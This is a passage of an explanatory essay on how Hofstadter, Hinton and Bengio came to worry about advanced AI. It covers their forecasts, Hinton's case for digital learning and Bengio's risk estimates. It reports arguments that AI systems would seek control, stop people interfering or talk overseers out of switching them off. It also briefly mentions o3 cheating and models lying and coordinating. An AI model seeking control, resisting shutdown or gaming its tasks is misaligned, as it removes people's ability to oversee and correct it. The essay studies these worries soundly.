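He also thought analogy was central to thinking. In one of his puzzles, ABC becomes ABD, and the solver has to decide what XYZ should become. The obvious rule is to move the last letter forward by one, but nothing comes after Z. A neat answer is WYZ, which treats the end of the alphabet as a mirror image of the beginning and moves the first letter back instead. To find it, a solver has to notice that the obvious rule has failed and look at the problem in a new way. People make analogies constantly, as when they call a new scandal another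 Watergate.

The computers Hofstadter programmed in the 1960s were so rigid that a single typing error would ruin a program. He saw AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave fluidly, and thought it would take hundreds of years. He never thought it impossible, since a brain obeys physical law and a computer could in principle simulate one. But he did not expect full human intelligence to come from anything much simpler in design than a brain.

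The theory alone does not imply that AI would take centuries. Self-reference can be simple (a short program can print its own text), and the theory gives no measure of how much skill at analogy a mind needs. Hofstadter also judged that the mechanisms were rich and hard to build, and he wanted this to be true. He said in a September 2007 interview that success within a few decades would make him "dramatically lose respect for humanity" (Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder, 2008, *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"*).

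### Chess and Chopin

In his 1979 book, Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat every human at chess unless it also had general intelligence. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had persuaded him that the best players recognise types of position and the strategy each type calls for. Programs of the 1970s instead searched through possible moves, and played like good amateurs. Later programs still relied on search, but faster computers let them search much further, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

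Hofstadter at first defended his theory by deciding that it didn't apply to chess. He wrote that the result showed chess was more mechanical than people had realised, as computers had already shown about calculation, and that human intelligence was still profound. This was a reasonable response to one failed prediction, but if he had said the same about every ability that programs matched, no program could have counted as evidence against the theory.

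He found it much harder to give up his view of music. He had predicted in his book that no program would write beautiful music until it had emotions as complex as a person's, and he later said he would have staked his life on this. In the 1990s the composer David Cope had a program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), that recombined patterns from a composer's scores into new pieces in the same style. Hofstadter played one of its imitation Chopin mazurkas on his piano and was deeply troubled.

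At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, Hofstadter had a pianist play a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by the program EMI. Many of the music faculty in the audience took EMI's piece for Chopin's. A vote on two short pieces is weak evidence, since a guess has an even chance of being right. EMI could also imitate Chopin only because Chopin had written the originals. Still, the program plainly had no emotions, and its mazurka had fooled experts in the field where Hofstadter felt safest.

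### The Stanford symposium

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec each published a book predicting that computers would overtake people in the coming century. Hofstadter organised a symposium on superintelligent machines at Indiana University that year. He held another at Stanford on 1 April 2000, called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The announcement, which the computing pioneer Engelbart (2000) forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, described the two men's scenarios as "surrealistic" but not the work of crackpots. Despite the date, "The question was serious", wrote Kevin Kelly, one of the panellists, in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*

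*Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an attendee's report from The Integrity Papers, put the audience at 700 to 800. Hofstadter said he had picked speakers sympathetic to the idea of machine minds because he wanted to discuss what would follow if such minds existed. His own question was "Who will be 'we'?", by which he meant whether intelligent machines that came after people would count as their descendants, as great-grandchildren do.

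Bill Joy, whose essay in *Wired* had just appeared, warned that such systems would have no values to guide them and would do things nobody expected. According to organism.earth's transcript of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec answered that societies develop defences against dangerous technologies much as organisms evolved immune systems. He put the possibility of stopping the research at "essentially zero". Joy's warning comes close to the premise that machines' objectives may differ from what people want. Hofstadter therefore heard a version of that premise from outside the rationalist and Oxford networks, but he has not made it part of his own case.

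Hofstadter was interested in the question before the symposium. He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that in about 1993 he wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?" He changed the year to 2093 a few years later and now wonders whether it should be 2033. He was recalling events from three decades earlier, but the attendee's report from April 2000 gives both 2493 and 2093.

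In 2007 Hofstadter still thought Kurzweil's future was "Centuries, at least" away, though he admitted he didn't know. He also said that it would "spell the end of human life" and that he wouldn't want to be there. He already thought the outcome would be terrible, and later he mainly changed his mind about when it would happen.

### From Google to GPT-4

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former doctoral student of Hofstadter's, opens her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* with a meeting at Google that she attended with him in May 2014. Hofstadter told about 20 engineers that he was terrified. They seemed mystified, and several of them expected human-level AI within 30 years but were not frightened by it.

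Mitchell concluded that Hofstadter feared intelligence would prove too easy to produce, a mere "bag of tricks". He told her that if a small chip could trivialise minds like Chopin's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about. But he also said that people might become "relics", and that he didn't want his children to be left in the dust. Mitchell took her quotations from an interview after the meeting, though she says they match what he told the engineers.

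Large language models then failed to fit the theory at all. In the mid-1960s Hofstadter had written a program that filled grammatical patterns with random words. Some of its sentences sounded sensible, but he decided they meant nothing, because symbols have meaning only when they consistently track things in the world. In 2023 he told Kim that systems like ChatGPT now used symbols this way a great deal of the time. They still made absurd mistakes, and he had seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, although *n* = 1 gives 4. But he reasoned that if there was meaning, there were ideas, and if there were ideas, there was thinking and some degree of consciousness. He described the experience as traumatic, "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing".

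The design of the models also surprised him, because signals pass through a language model's layers in one direction, whereas his theory had made loops essential. Readers of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), a LessWrong post about the interview, pointed out a loop outside the layers. The model produces a piece of a word, adds it to the text and processes the text again, much as a person writes down a thought and rereads it. The readers disagreed about how much information this loop carries compared with those in a brain. If the loop matters a great deal, Hofstadter may have given up more of his theory than he needed to.

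His article in *The Atlantic* appeared within days of the LessWrong post and has a very different tone. Someone had sent him a text in which GPT-4, writing in his voice, explained why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Decoder (2023) reported that he called it "a travesty from top to bottom" and said he was baffled that people found such systems attractive. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) reproduces a passage in which he called the models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they fill the world with fakery. The article and the interview are compatible, since a system can write badly now and still be improving very fast. But the threat in the article comes from what people do with poor imitations, while in the interview it comes from machines that are better than people.

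### Humbled, overtaken or powerless

Hofstadter's fears are easier to assess one at a time, by asking whether each would come true even if machines did exactly what people wanted.

| Fear | His example | With perfectly obedient machines |
|---|---|---|
| Human minds prove simple | A small chip that equals Chopin | Still happens |
| Fakery spreads | GPT-4's imitation of him | Still happens, because people ask for it |
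| Machines far surpass people | Machines as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches | Still happens, but people could stay in charge |
| Machines destroy humanity | None, though he calls it "certainly conceivable" | Happens only if someone orders it |

Being surpassed by machines does not by itself make people powerless. People lose to chess programs but still run the tournaments and decide when to switch the programs on. The comparison with cockroaches also assumes that the machines would have aims that lead them to harm people, which Hofstadter has not argued. People poison cockroaches because they want clean kitchens, and greater intelligence would not make them do it without that aim.

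Hofstadter argues for only one of the four premises, the one about ability. He thinks minds are physical, which implies that superhuman machines are possible, and recent progress has persuaded him that they may come soon. He asserts that the change can't be undone, telling Kim that people may already have "set the forest on fire". In 2025 he compared humanity to a driver who accelerates into thickening fog. But he doesn't explain why machines' objectives would differ from what people want, or why machines would seek control.

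### What a failed forecast is worth

If Mitchell is right about Hofstadter's fear in 2014, a sceptic can fairly object that disappointment with a theory of mind is not evidence of danger. The first aeroplane would have disproved a biologist's theory that flight needs feathers, but it would not have shown that aeroplanes were dangerous. The strength of Hofstadter's feelings is also a poor guide to danger, because he said that EMI terrified him too, and EMI could only write music.

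Hofstadter's failed forecast is better evidence than his feelings. Someone who has badly overestimated how hard a thing is should expect it sooner. In an invented example, a person in 1980 is 90% sure that human-level AI needs deep mechanisms that will take centuries to build, and gives a 10% chance that simpler methods will be enough. She gives fluent conversation with a machine by 2023 a 5% chance if deep mechanisms are necessary and a 50% chance if they are not. When it happens, her confidence that they are necessary falls from 90% to about 47%. If the chance of human-level machines by 2050 is 2% if deep mechanisms are necessary and 50% if they are not, her overall estimate rises from about 7% to about 27%.

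Her calculation does not predict what the machines would do. An earlier date matters to people who already have reasons to think the machines could be dangerous, because it leaves less time to make them safe. The calculation is only a forecast about technology to anyone who rejects the premises about objectives and control.

A sceptic can also respond to language models as Hofstadter once responded to Deep Blue, and decide that conversation is more mechanical than people had thought. Mitchell, who knew his worries better than almost anyone, remained sceptical. But conversation draws on far more of what people know than chess does, and Hofstadter had settled on his test for meaning decades before language models existed. He applied it even though he hated the answer, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain his change of mind. His new dates are not reliable on that account, however. He told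 Kim that part of him said five years, part of him said twenty, and another part had no idea.

### Contact without conversion

Hofstadter's concern arose independently of the rationalist and Oxford networks. Cope's program and the books by Kurzweil and Moravec had already troubled him when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Stanford departments and programmes helped sponsor that year's symposium. Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy were all outside both networks, though they shared some intellectual origins with Yudkowsky.

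Hofstadter met the founding figures of both networks later. In April 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a press release for an event that his institute co-sponsored (*Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006). Hofstadter was on the programme with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, to discuss how likely it was that "superminds" would eclipse or absorb people within a few decades. Sixteen months after the event he was still talking about centuries rather than decades, and he described enthusiasts for the singularity as overgrown teenage science-fiction addicts. The summit evidently did not convert him. He changed his mind because of the programs, and his reasons owe little to either network.

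His 2023 judgement is less independent of other scientists' views. He was reacting to the same language models as everyone else, and he told Kim about an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said part of him regretted his life's work. Hofstadter also influenced at least one person in the field. In *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who works professionally on existential risks from AI recalls studying computer science because of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

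## Geoffrey Hinton: digital and biological learning compared

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had second thoughts about his life's work, as Hofstadter mentioned. In 1986 he co-wrote a paper in *Nature* on backpropagation, the procedure by which most neural networks now learn. In 2012 a network he built with two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Like Hofstadter, he decided in early 2023 that machines would overtake people much sooner than he had expected. He also had an engineering reason that other people can check, which is that digital computers can share what they learn in a way that brains cannot.

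### A plan to save energy

Hinton was then working part-time at Google, trying to find out how to run large language models on about 30 watts instead of megawatts. He describes this work in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), an automatic transcript. The brain uses less power than an ordinary light bulb, so he looked for ways to make the hardware more like a brain. For fifty years he had assumed that any such change would also make AI work better.

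According to Toronto Life's December 2023 profile, *Rage Against the Machine*, Hinton's brain-like system saved power but was less capable and passed on what it had learned slowly. He concluded that digital computation has an advantage the brain can never have. He called this an "epiphany" at an October 2023 panel discussion recorded by CBMM (2023), a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

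The chatbots also impressed him. ChatGPT could explain why the jokes he gave it were funny, and he told Toronto Life that this was far more reasoning than people had expected a few years earlier. The University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* names ChatGPT and PaLM, Google's language model, as the kind of system that may have an advantage over people. Explaining a joke is a fair test of understanding because it requires knowing what a listener would expect and how the punchline upsets that, though it is a weaker test if someone has already explained the joke online.

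### What identical copies can share

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each simulated neuron affects the next. During training, the network answers an example, and backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would reduce the error. Many computers can do this together:

1. Developers put an exact copy of the network on each computer.
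2. Each copy studies different data and works out how its weights should change.
3. The computers average those changes.
4. Every copy applies the average, so the copies are identical again and can start on the next batch.

A hypothetical network with a single weight shows why this works. It multiplies its input by the weight, which starts at 1. After each example, it calculates a change to the weight equal to 0.2 × the error × the input.

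| Copy | Input | Correct answer | Network's answer | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | +0.4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | +0.8 |

The average change is +0.6, so both copies now have a weight of 1.6. Copy A would answer 3.2 to copy B's example, which it has never seen. If it had learned only from its own example, it would have answered 2.8, further from the correct answer of 4. One computer that studied both examples would have calculated the same average but done twice as much work. With 10,000 copies, a network can in principle get through its data 10,000 times as fast.

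The copies have to be identical because a change to one weight makes sense only alongside all the others. In WNYC Studios' November 2023 interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he points out that telling another person the strengths of the connections in your brain would be no use, because their brain is wired differently.

People have to use language instead. A speaker produces a sentence, and the listener tries to work out how to change their own brain so that they might have said the same thing. Hinton says that copies of a model can share trillions of bits, but he puts a sentence at about 100, according to *Hinton*, a viewer's online notes on one of his lectures. At that rate, conveying a trillion bits would take ten billion sentences, or nearly 1,600 years of speaking one every five seconds, day and night.

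The comparison exaggerates the difference because it measures bits rather than knowledge. Most of the bits in one round of sharing record tiny adjustments. A short sentence such as "the bridge is down" can change a driver's whole route because she already knows about bridges and roads. Still, even the best teacher can't give a student ten years of experience in an afternoon, while a computer can load another copy's weights in much less time.

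### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Hinton calls the brain's way of working "mortal computation". In an ordinary computer, by contrast, the software is separate from the hardware. No two transistors are exactly alike, so engineers make each one switch firmly between two states and ignore the small differences. This takes precise manufacturing and a lot of power, but any suitable computer can then run the same program and get the same result.

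An analogue computer would compute directly with the physical properties of its parts. A component could store a weight as its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. The current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the component multiplies the two without digital arithmetic. But because every component is slightly different, the network would learn weights that suited its own chip. Those weights would be wrong for any other chip, and when the chip failed, the knowledge would be lost.

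In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes how some of an older analogue computer's knowledge could survive. A younger one could learn to imitate its outputs, much as a student learns from a teacher. He calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

Such a computer could not use backpropagation either. In an interview on the website of the investment firm Radical Ventures, Hinton explains that backpropagation requires a perfect model of how every neuron responded to the input, which nobody has without knowing exactly how the hardware behaves. Other learning procedures do work on analogue hardware, but he says that none found so far works nearly as well as backpropagation for very large networks. A better procedure might weaken this part of his case, though the point about copying would still hold.

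### How much the advantage is worth

One objection is that people need far less data. A child learns to talk after hearing a tiny fraction as many words as a language model's training data contains. If a brain learned 1,000 times as much from each example as a network does, 1,000 copies of the network would only learn as fast as one brain. A company could still add more copies to learn faster than the brain, but their advantage in learning would be much smaller than their advantage in bandwidth.

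Hinton replied to this objection at the MIT panel by saying that people had been comparing an MIT undergraduate, who already knows a great deal, with a network that knows nothing. He said the difference in how much data they need is much smaller when the undergraduate and a large language model both learn a new task. This is a fair correction, but it leaves out how much text the model was trained on beforehand. A model that learns a task from a few examples in its input also usually does so without changing its weights, so the averaging Hinton describes does not pass that learning to its copies unless developers later train on the results.

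The copies also need different data, since 10,000 copies that read the same book learn no more than one copy would. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the same panel that the internet had done for AI what coal and oil did for the Industrial Revolution. People had spent several decades writing text that developers could then use. Weight sharing explains how a model can absorb more of what people already know than any one person could, but not how it would discover things that nobody knows.

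For that, a system needs new data, from experiments or from its own practice. Pietro Perona, a computer-vision researcher on the panel, argued that a machine has to carry out experiments to understand causes and not just correlations. Sharing would help too, because 10,000 robots could pool more than 27 years of practice in a day, but it would not speed up an experiment that takes a year.

Hinton also takes the amount that the models know as a sign that backpropagation may be a better learning procedure than the brain's. In a talk in early May 2023, he said that they know about a thousand times as much as a person, with far fewer connections (reported in Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). Later that month he told the New Statesman that ChatGPT had about one trillion connections and the brain 100 trillion, of which at least ten trillion store knowledge.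 On these figures, the model holds at least 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection as the brain.

The figures are very rough, because knowledge has no unit of measurement. The connections in a person's brain also store skills, such as how to peel an orange or recognise a friend from behind, which a count of facts leaves out. Nor does such a count measure intelligence, since an encyclopaedia contains more facts than any of its readers know and nobody thinks it is more intelligent than they are.

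Hinton answers that a language model uses what it knows. He argues that a system has to understand what a text is about to predict the next word well. Nick Frosst, his first employee at Google's AI laboratory in Toronto, told Toronto Life that the models only predict words and can't "go rogue". Hinton replied that calling a model a collection of other people's text is like calling a person a collection of bits of the animals they have eaten. This is an argument against the idea that a model merely stores and repeats text. It doesn't settle whether a model could go rogue, because a system could understand text very well without having any aims of its own.

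His argument also includes no date for when AI might become smarter than people. In 2023 he thought this might happen in five to twenty years, but his earlier forecasts had been wrong in both directions. In 2015 he said that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070, which he later thought was much too late. In 2016 he predicted that AI would be much better than doctors at reading medical images by 2021, and he admitted to Digital Watch's interviewer that this was wrong.

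The objections reduce the advantage but don't remove it. Digital systems can still combine experience from many places at once and keep it when a machine breaks. This is good evidence that they could surpass people at tasks where useful data is plentiful, but weaker evidence about tasks where it is scarce.

### From ability to control

Summaries of two of Hinton's talks share a technical argument, but only one adds a claim about AI taking control. *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), summarises a lecture that the centre helped to organise there on 25 May. It concludes that digital computation may soon be "much more intelligent than us". The MIT abstract makes the same argument in nearly the same words, then adds that people probably could not stop a digital superintelligence if it ever wanted to take control.

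Weight sharing does not make that "if" more likely, since a network that only translates recipes could learn from 10,000 copies of itself in the same way. The abstract even suggests that digital intelligences should be less prone to religion and war than people, because they are immortal and did not evolve.

In the May talk that Brown reports, two days after the *New York Times* published his warning, Hinton gave a separate reason to expect danger. He said that sooner or later someone would give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and that they would quickly realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal" because it helps with other goals. Omohundro and Bostrom had published this argument, known as instrumental convergence, years earlier, but Brown's report does not mention a source for it.

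He explained the idea more fully in the WNYC Studios interview with Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker*. Rothman asked why AI systems would decide to take over. Hinton first repeated a remark by a senior European Commission official, whom he didn't name, who had asked why they wouldn't, given what people had done. The remark is a joke about human failings and doesn't explain what motive a machine would have. Hinton then said that an AI system needs to set itself intermediate goals to be useful, just as someone who wants to fly to the United States has to get to an airport first. He said that such systems would soon conclude that the best plan was to stop people from interfering.

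The airport example usefully adds to Omohundro's chess-playing robot by showing why companies will want systems that choose their own subgoals. But a traveller who needs a flight doesn't normally try to gain control of the airline, and Bostrom had allowed that expansion is not worthwhile for every agent. Hinton told the New Statesman that nobody knows what motives existing systems have, if they have any. He said he was confident only that there was "not nothing to worry about".

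Copying can help or hinder people trying to recover from a loss of control, depending on who controls the copies. If a system's weights are on many computers, destroying one computer achieves little. But people can also keep an earlier version of the system, restore it, and send a repair to every copy.

Hinton doubts the off switch would work, mainly because he expects people to depend on AI too heavily to turn it off and thinks a superintelligent system could persuade whoever held the switch not to use it. Neither reason involves copying. He asked Toronto Life's reporter to imagine a world run by two-year-olds, where an adult could take power by promising free candy.

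### Keeping machines dependent, or making them care

At first Hinton had few remedies to suggest. He told Rothman that he had no advice to give, and that climate change was different because everyone knew what a solution would look like. He had suggested to the New Statesman that people might keep AI dependent on them, so that "it can't do without us". But in the talk that Brown reports, he had said that AI might keep people only as long as it needed them to run the power stations. Companies have strong reasons to build better robots, which would end that kind of dependence.

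He has also supported more conventional measures. In October 2023 he and 23 other experts asked the leading AI companies to spend a third of their research and development budgets on safety and ethics. They wanted governments to keep a register of large AI systems, require companies to report dangerous behaviour, and protect whistleblowers.

After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, Hinton proposed a different approach, in which people would accept that machines will be more powerful than they are and try to shape the machines' goals. TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* describes his hope for a future with AI based on care rather than dominance. He had already said in 2023 that people might be able to make AI systems care more about people than about themselves.

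The plan offers one answer to Hinton's own challenge. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a newsletter article about one of his podcast interviews, quotes him as asking for "one case where a smarter thing has been controlled by a dumber one". A baby that gets its mother out of bed at night is arguably such a case. But mothers' care for their babies evolved over a long time, and Hinton stresses that digital intelligences did not evolve, so developers would have to train them to care in the same way.

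Hinton told Digital Watch that developers could make a model empathetic by training it on data that shows empathy. This might produce a system that cares about people, or one that only talks as if it does. The cheating by OpenAI's o3 showed that a model's behaviour can differ from what it says. Maternal care therefore describes what successful alignment might look like, but there is still no method for achieving it.

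### A remark in 2015 and an email in 2023

By 2015, about eight years before he gave his own warning, Hinton had come across the Oxford network's subject and accepted one of its main worries, though the danger did not yet alarm him. In a brief exchange included in *The New Yorker*'s profile of Bostrom that year, he said there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

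The New Statesman's interviewer asked why this had not been enough to alarm him at the time. Hinton replied that he cares much more about things that will happen in his children's lifetime than about things that won't. In 2015 he had thought the danger was at least 55 years away. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who disagrees with him about the risk, wrote in 2023 that Hinton had "only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago". That is not quite right, but LeCun was right that Hinton had not previously thought machines were close to human ability.

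Hinton was already alarmed when he contacted Roger Grosse, an AI researcher and colleague at Toronto, in early 2023, according to both men. Hinton remembers speaking to Grosse and other worried people around March, and says they encouraged him to go public. The New Statesman dates the contact to February. Grosse told the magazine that Hinton had emailed to say he was concerned about the rate of progress and thought there was "a good chance of ending humanity in the next 20 years".

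Hinton resigned from Google on 31 March, partly to speak freely and partly because he was 75 and had meant to retire anyway. The news became public at the start of May. In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) interviewed him within minutes of the announcement, and Hinton said he had been unable to sleep for months. He said this while his memory was still fresh, so it supports his later account of when his alarm began.

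Hinton's income came from neither the rationalist nor the Oxford network. He had taught at Toronto since 1987, and Google had paid $44 million for the company he founded with his students. His contacts with people concerned about AI grew after he went public with his concern, when CSER co-organised his lecture and Elon Musk telephoned him. By the end of 2023 Grosse was working at Anthropic, an AI company co-founded by Dario Amodei, first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". This does not show where Grosse's own concern came from.

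The comparison between digital and biological learning came from Hinton's own work, so his judgement that machines may surpass people is independent evidence. His claim about control may not be independent. He told Rothman that he was "a latecomer to worrying about the risks" and that others had talked about them much more. The argument is short enough that he could have worked it out himself, but by the May talk he had spoken to several people who were already frightened, and the idea had been in print for fifteen years. His support for it adds little to the evidence that Omohundro and Bostrom had already offered.

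## Yoshua Bengio: ChatGPT and a revised timetable

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. He spoke out about the dangers of AI in March 2023, a few weeks before Hinton, and told Time that they had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". But Bengio had read and understood Russell's argument about loss of control four years earlier, and had carried on with his work.

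Bengio's fullest account of what changed is his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote it within nine months of ChatGPT's release, so his memory of those months was fresh. Hindsight is more likely to have affected what he says about 2019.

### An argument understood and set aside

Bengio began graduate work in the mid-1980s, hoping to explain intelligence with a few simple principles, similar to the laws of physics. In 2003 he showed that a neural network could learn patterns in language by predicting the next word, which is how developers still begin training large language models.

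In about 2013, Bengio first came across the idea that AI might threaten humanity. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, an interview from autumn 2023, he recalled supervising the master's degree of David Krueger, who was already very concerned. Bengio didn't pay much attention. He cared about the social effects of AI and worked on discrimination, a declaration on responsible AI and a ban on autonomous weapons, but he saw loss of control as a distant problem.

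In 2019 he read and evaluated a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He writes that he understood the danger of misalignment "intellectually" but still thought that AI research was on a good path. He gives several reasons:

- Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away.
- The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them.
- Society would enjoy large benefits long before any danger arose.
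- Human-level AI would probably work very differently from current systems, so nobody could design safety measures for it yet.

The other three reasons depend on the first. If human-level AI is ten years away, then today's systems are not far behind people, the benefits and the danger may arrive together, and researchers already have a fair idea of what kind of system they need to make safe.

Even so, a distant date doesn't answer Russell's argument, because Russell also expected a long wait and still wanted people to prepare. In an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) gave a less flattering explanation for his response. He wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning" because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

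### The missing ability

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio immediately looked for its failures. He found cases where it was incoherent and took them as a sign that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, though, he grew more impressed by its mastery of language and found that in most cases it could at least appear to reason.

Psychologists call quick, intuitive thinking "system 1" and slow, deliberate thinking "system 2". Bengio thought neural networks had become good at the first and lacked the second, and he had spent almost a decade trying to supply it. Some of his papers argued that current designs were missing necessary ingredients. His long timetable therefore rested on a specific technical claim, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, undermined it:

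1. GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning.
2. Its developers had probably not changed the basic design. They had used more computing power, trained for longer, or found more or better data.
3. Bengio had been working for over two years on a new way to train large networks, which he thought might close the rest of the gap.

Bengio could keep his old timetable only if he expected two routes to better reasoning to fail. More computing power might continue to improve reasoning without a new idea, and if it stopped helping, his own laboratory might already have the new idea needed.

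The second step was a guess, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design, and researchers are often too hopeful about their own unfinished methods. Solving the obstacle Bengio could see might also reveal another. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted earlier that summer, Bengio accepts that this often happens in research. He replies that nobody can be sure it will happen this time, and that companies were spending billions of dollars on the known gaps.

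His new estimate for human-level AI was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. The FAQ gives the same range, but as a 95% confidence interval for superhuman AI, and puts his earlier estimate at 20 to 100 years instead of decades to centuries. These differences suggest a rough personal judgement more than a calculation.

Events have supported one part of it. The FAQ suggested that developers might keep the existing kind of network and train it with new objectives, on examples beyond the data people had collected, until it reasoned better. As Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), developers now let models write out a private chain of thought before answering, and use trial and error to reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers.

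### What he took from other people

| Part of his argument | Main source | When |
|---|---|---|
| A machine's aims may differ from what people want | Russell's book | 2019 |
| Human-level AI may be 5 to 20 years away | His own research, and the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Winter and spring 2023 |
| Superhuman AI would follow from human-level AI | Hinton's Cambridge lecture on the advantages of digital computers | May 2023 |
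| Nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable | Writing on AI safety | 2023 |
| Survival and control are useful for almost any goal | Writing on AI safety | By summer 2023 |

Hinton's lecture came after Bengio had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for more caution with systems more powerful than GPT-4. The lecture therefore strengthened a concern he already had.

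Bengio also worried about deliberate misuse, a concern that did not depend on a theory of machine goals. A little extra training could turn a harmless model into a malicious one at almost no cost. A free program called Auto-GPT already let anyone turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet.

Bengio thanks 15 people for comments on the essay, most of them colleagues and students at Mila, his research institute in Montreal. Krueger has the clearest tie to the rationalist network, since he posts on LessWrong. Sören Mindermann had written a paper with Stuart Armstrong of FHI. The FAQ's longer list includes Russell and Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI. The acknowledgments don't show what anyone contributed, but Bengio has said in interviews that Krueger, his student, exposed him to these ideas.

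In the essay, Bengio also credits Allan Dafoe, who had led FHI's work on AI governance, with the point that caution means different things to a scientist and a decision-maker. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought it conservative to play down the 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Bengio sides with Szilard, and near the end he asks his own field "what if we succeed?", a version of Russell's old question.

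### When a borrowed argument starts to matter

Bengio described his change of mind to Obsolete as "one plus one equals two". Russell's book had persuaded him that controlling AI was hard, and ChatGPT persuaded him that the problem might arrive soon. A method in the FAQ shows why neither was enough alone. It asks readers to estimate four probabilities:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system that a midsize company can afford.
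- *B*: if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if so, someone will make such a system autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: existing defences will prevent a catastrophe even if *B* or *C* happens.

The risk is then roughly

*A* × [1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*),

where the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens. Bengio leaves the values to the reader. In an invented example, someone puts *B* at 20% and *D* at 60% throughout. A book like Russell's raises her estimate of *C* from 5% to 50%, and a system like ChatGPT raises her estimate of *A* from 1% to 35%. (A person who spreads 90% evenly over 5 to 20 years, with 5% on either side, gives about a 35% chance of human-level AI within ten years.)

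| | Before the book (*C* = 5%) | After the book (*C* = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot (*A* = 1%) | 0.1% | 0.24% |
| After the chatbot (*A* = 35%) | 3.4% | 8.4% |

The book alone changes her total by about a seventh of a percentage point, which she might well ignore. After the chatbot, the same change of mind about misalignment changes it by five points. An inherited argument can therefore have almost no effect on someone for years, then become important when they find their own evidence for the premise it lacked. Hinton followed a similar path between 2015 and 2023.

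The result in this example depends partly on the ten-year limit. Over a hundred years, *A* would have been high even in 2019, and the book would have mattered at once. An argument about a distant danger has no effect only when people give little weight to distant dangers or expect somebody else to deal with them in time.

Bengio's main contribution as an independent judge is on the timetable. He had studied the missing ability for years, and he revised a view he had published. But he was looking at the same chatbots as Hinton and Hofstadter, so their three estimates rest on much of the same evidence. On misalignment he mainly agrees with Russell. He was qualified to find faults in Russell's book and had reasons to want to, so his agreement is stronger evidence than if he had merely repeated the argument, but weaker than if he had reached it separately.

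### Whether he was primed

By his own account, Bengio noticed ChatGPT's failures first, and his papers and his pride in his career both gave him reasons to go on finding them. If hearing so much about dangerous AI from Krueger and Russell had primed him to see a threat in the first impressive chatbot, he would probably have noticed its strengths first. Later he talked to people who thought all would be well, hoping they would reassure him, but they did not convince him.

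The sceptic is right that Bengio's earlier reading affected how he interpreted the new timetable. Without it, he might have welcomed the news that human-level AI was close, since he had worked towards it for more than 35 years. But any argument a person understands affects how they interpret later evidence. Understanding the arguments for AI risk also doesn't guarantee alarm, since LeCun has debated the subject with Bengio many times and remains unconvinced.

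Skeptics have more reason to question the role of Bengio's emotions. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had not taken the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. A year later he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that reason alone is too weak for most people, and that love had overcome his wish to feel good about his work. These feelings may explain why he acted on his estimate, but they aren't evidence that the estimate is right. Wiblin was wary of using psychology to explain either side's views, because critics similarly dismiss worried people by saying they have read too much science fiction.

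### Answering critics and chairing a report

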